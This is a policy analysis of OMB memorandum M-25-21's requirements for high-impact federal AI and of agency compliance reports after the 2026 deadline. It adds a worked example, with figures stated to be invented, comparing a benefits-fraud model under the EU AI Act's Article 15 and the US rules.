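The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, requires federal agencies to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), applies these practices where an AI output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. It presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, bail decisions and the detection of benefits fraud.

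Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. If the vendor won't share the model, the agency can run test cases through the system and examine the answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with the existing process and considers the effects of not using AI. Article 15 does not require this comparison. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.

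Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for changes in performance and train its operators. People affected by a decision must be able to get a timely human review and appeal, "when appropriate". The system must also have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". An agency that has never had a fail-safe could try to cite that wording to avoid adding one.

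If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop it. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days, recertify it every year, and normally publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The memorandum sets no maximum error rate and creates no rights for the public.

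### What agencies reported after the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop contacted 28 of them, examined their public lists of AI uses, and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | What it reported or published |
|---|---|
| Labor | All practices in place for its one high-impact use; non-compliant uses paused or ended |
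| Veterans Affairs | Compliance details for 90 high-impact uses; four more withdrawn from deployment |
| NASA | Guardrails in place for its one high-impact use, but monitoring plans unfinished and no independent review |
| State | One pilot retired; no appeal process listed for the other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One system relabelled as not high-impact; the one deployed high-impact use still short of the requirements |
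| Energy | Two Microsoft Copilot tools relabelled as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | No reply and no updated list |

The duty to stop seems to have had some effect, since Veterans Affairs withdrew four uses and Labor said it had paused or ended any that fell short. But relabelling a system is easier than fixing it. Relabelling may be correct for Copilot, an office assistant that seldom makes decisions about members of the public, though outsiders can't easily check. FedScoop found one waiver in use, which excused an Energy Department document-search tool from independent review. The tool should not have needed a waiver, because the department did not class it as high-impact.

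Homeland Security's silence is more worrying because its agents use an app that identifies people from photographs of their faces. A partial government shutdown had limited the department for more than 50 days, but agencies had known about similar requirements since the Biden administration issued an earlier version in March 2024. Even the complete entries are limited evidence, because the public can't tell from a filled-in testing field how often the system is wrong.

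### A benefits-fraud model under both regimes

Suppose a benefits office handles 100,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 are fraudulent (all figures are invented). A model flags 5,000 claims, and the office freezes payment on each until an investigator has looked at it. Of the flagged claims, 1,200 are fraudulent and 3,800 are honest. The model misses the other 800 fraudulent claims.

In Europe the model would probably be high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or withdraw them. The exemption for harmless systems does not cover systems that profile people, as a fraud score does. In the US the memorandum treats fraud detection as high-impact by default. An agency could argue that the principal basis for the decision is the investigator's judgement rather than the flag, but that would be hard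 to defend here because the flag alone stops the payment. A state agency would not have to follow the memorandum.

| | Article 15 | M-25-21 | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Declared in the instructions, with the measures used | Tested before use | Which measure, and what result is good enough |
| Present method | No comparison | Comparison in the impact assessment | How much better the model must be |
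| Changing conditions | Consistent performance and resilience to errors | Continued monitoring | How large a decline matters |
| Attack | Measures to prevent, detect and respond | Monitoring of security | How much resistance is enough |
| Failure | Backup or fail-safe plan as one option | Fail-safe where practicable | What counts as a safe state |

The provider could truthfully declare an accuracy of 95.4%, since the model is wrong about 4,600 claims in 100,000, but a model that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate. It would be more useful for the office to know that 76% of the people whose payments it freezes are honest.

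If a new claim form then doubles the number of false flags to 7,600, accuracy drops by less than four points, to 91.6%, and the provider might still call the model robust. But the share of flags that are correct falls from 24% to 14%, and twice as many honest people lose their payments. Both sets of rules would require someone to address a serious decline, but neither specifies which of these figures to monitor.

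The model can also create a feedback loop. If the office retrains it each year on the investigators' findings, the 800 missed frauds go into the training data as honest claims, and the model learns to pass similar ones. Article 15's clause on feedback loops covers systems that keep learning in use, which may not include a model retrained by hand each year. Nolte and colleagues think the general duty of accuracy may still require providers to address such loops. The office could look for missed frauds by investigating a random 1,000 of the 95,000 unflagged claims, and it should find about eight. The US duty to monitor could justify the same check but does not explicitly require it.

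The choice of safe state determines who bears the cost of a mistake. If a review takes a month and the average payment is €800, continuing to pay everyone who is flagged would send €960,000 a year to fraudsters, some of which the office might recover. Freezing the payments would delay about €3 million a year owed to honest people by a month, and some of them may be unable to pay their rent. The office could also set an automatic limit, for example by no longer freezing payments when the model flags more than 150 claims in a week, compared with the usual 96 or so. After the change of form, the model would flag about 170 a week, so the limit would take effect within a week or so. Both regimes would allow such a limit, but an office could also argue that it complies without one.

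When an agency starts using the model may matter as much as what the rules require. A European office that put it into service before December 2027 might not have to comply immediately. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing systems comply, and Mondaq considers it unclear how the amendment affects those systems. A US agency could begin with a pilot, which is exempt from the minimum practices if it is small and temporary. The agency should let people opt out of the pilot "when possible", but is unlikely to offer this if it is looking for fraud. Honest claimants could therefore have their payments frozen before the agency has completed the required tests.
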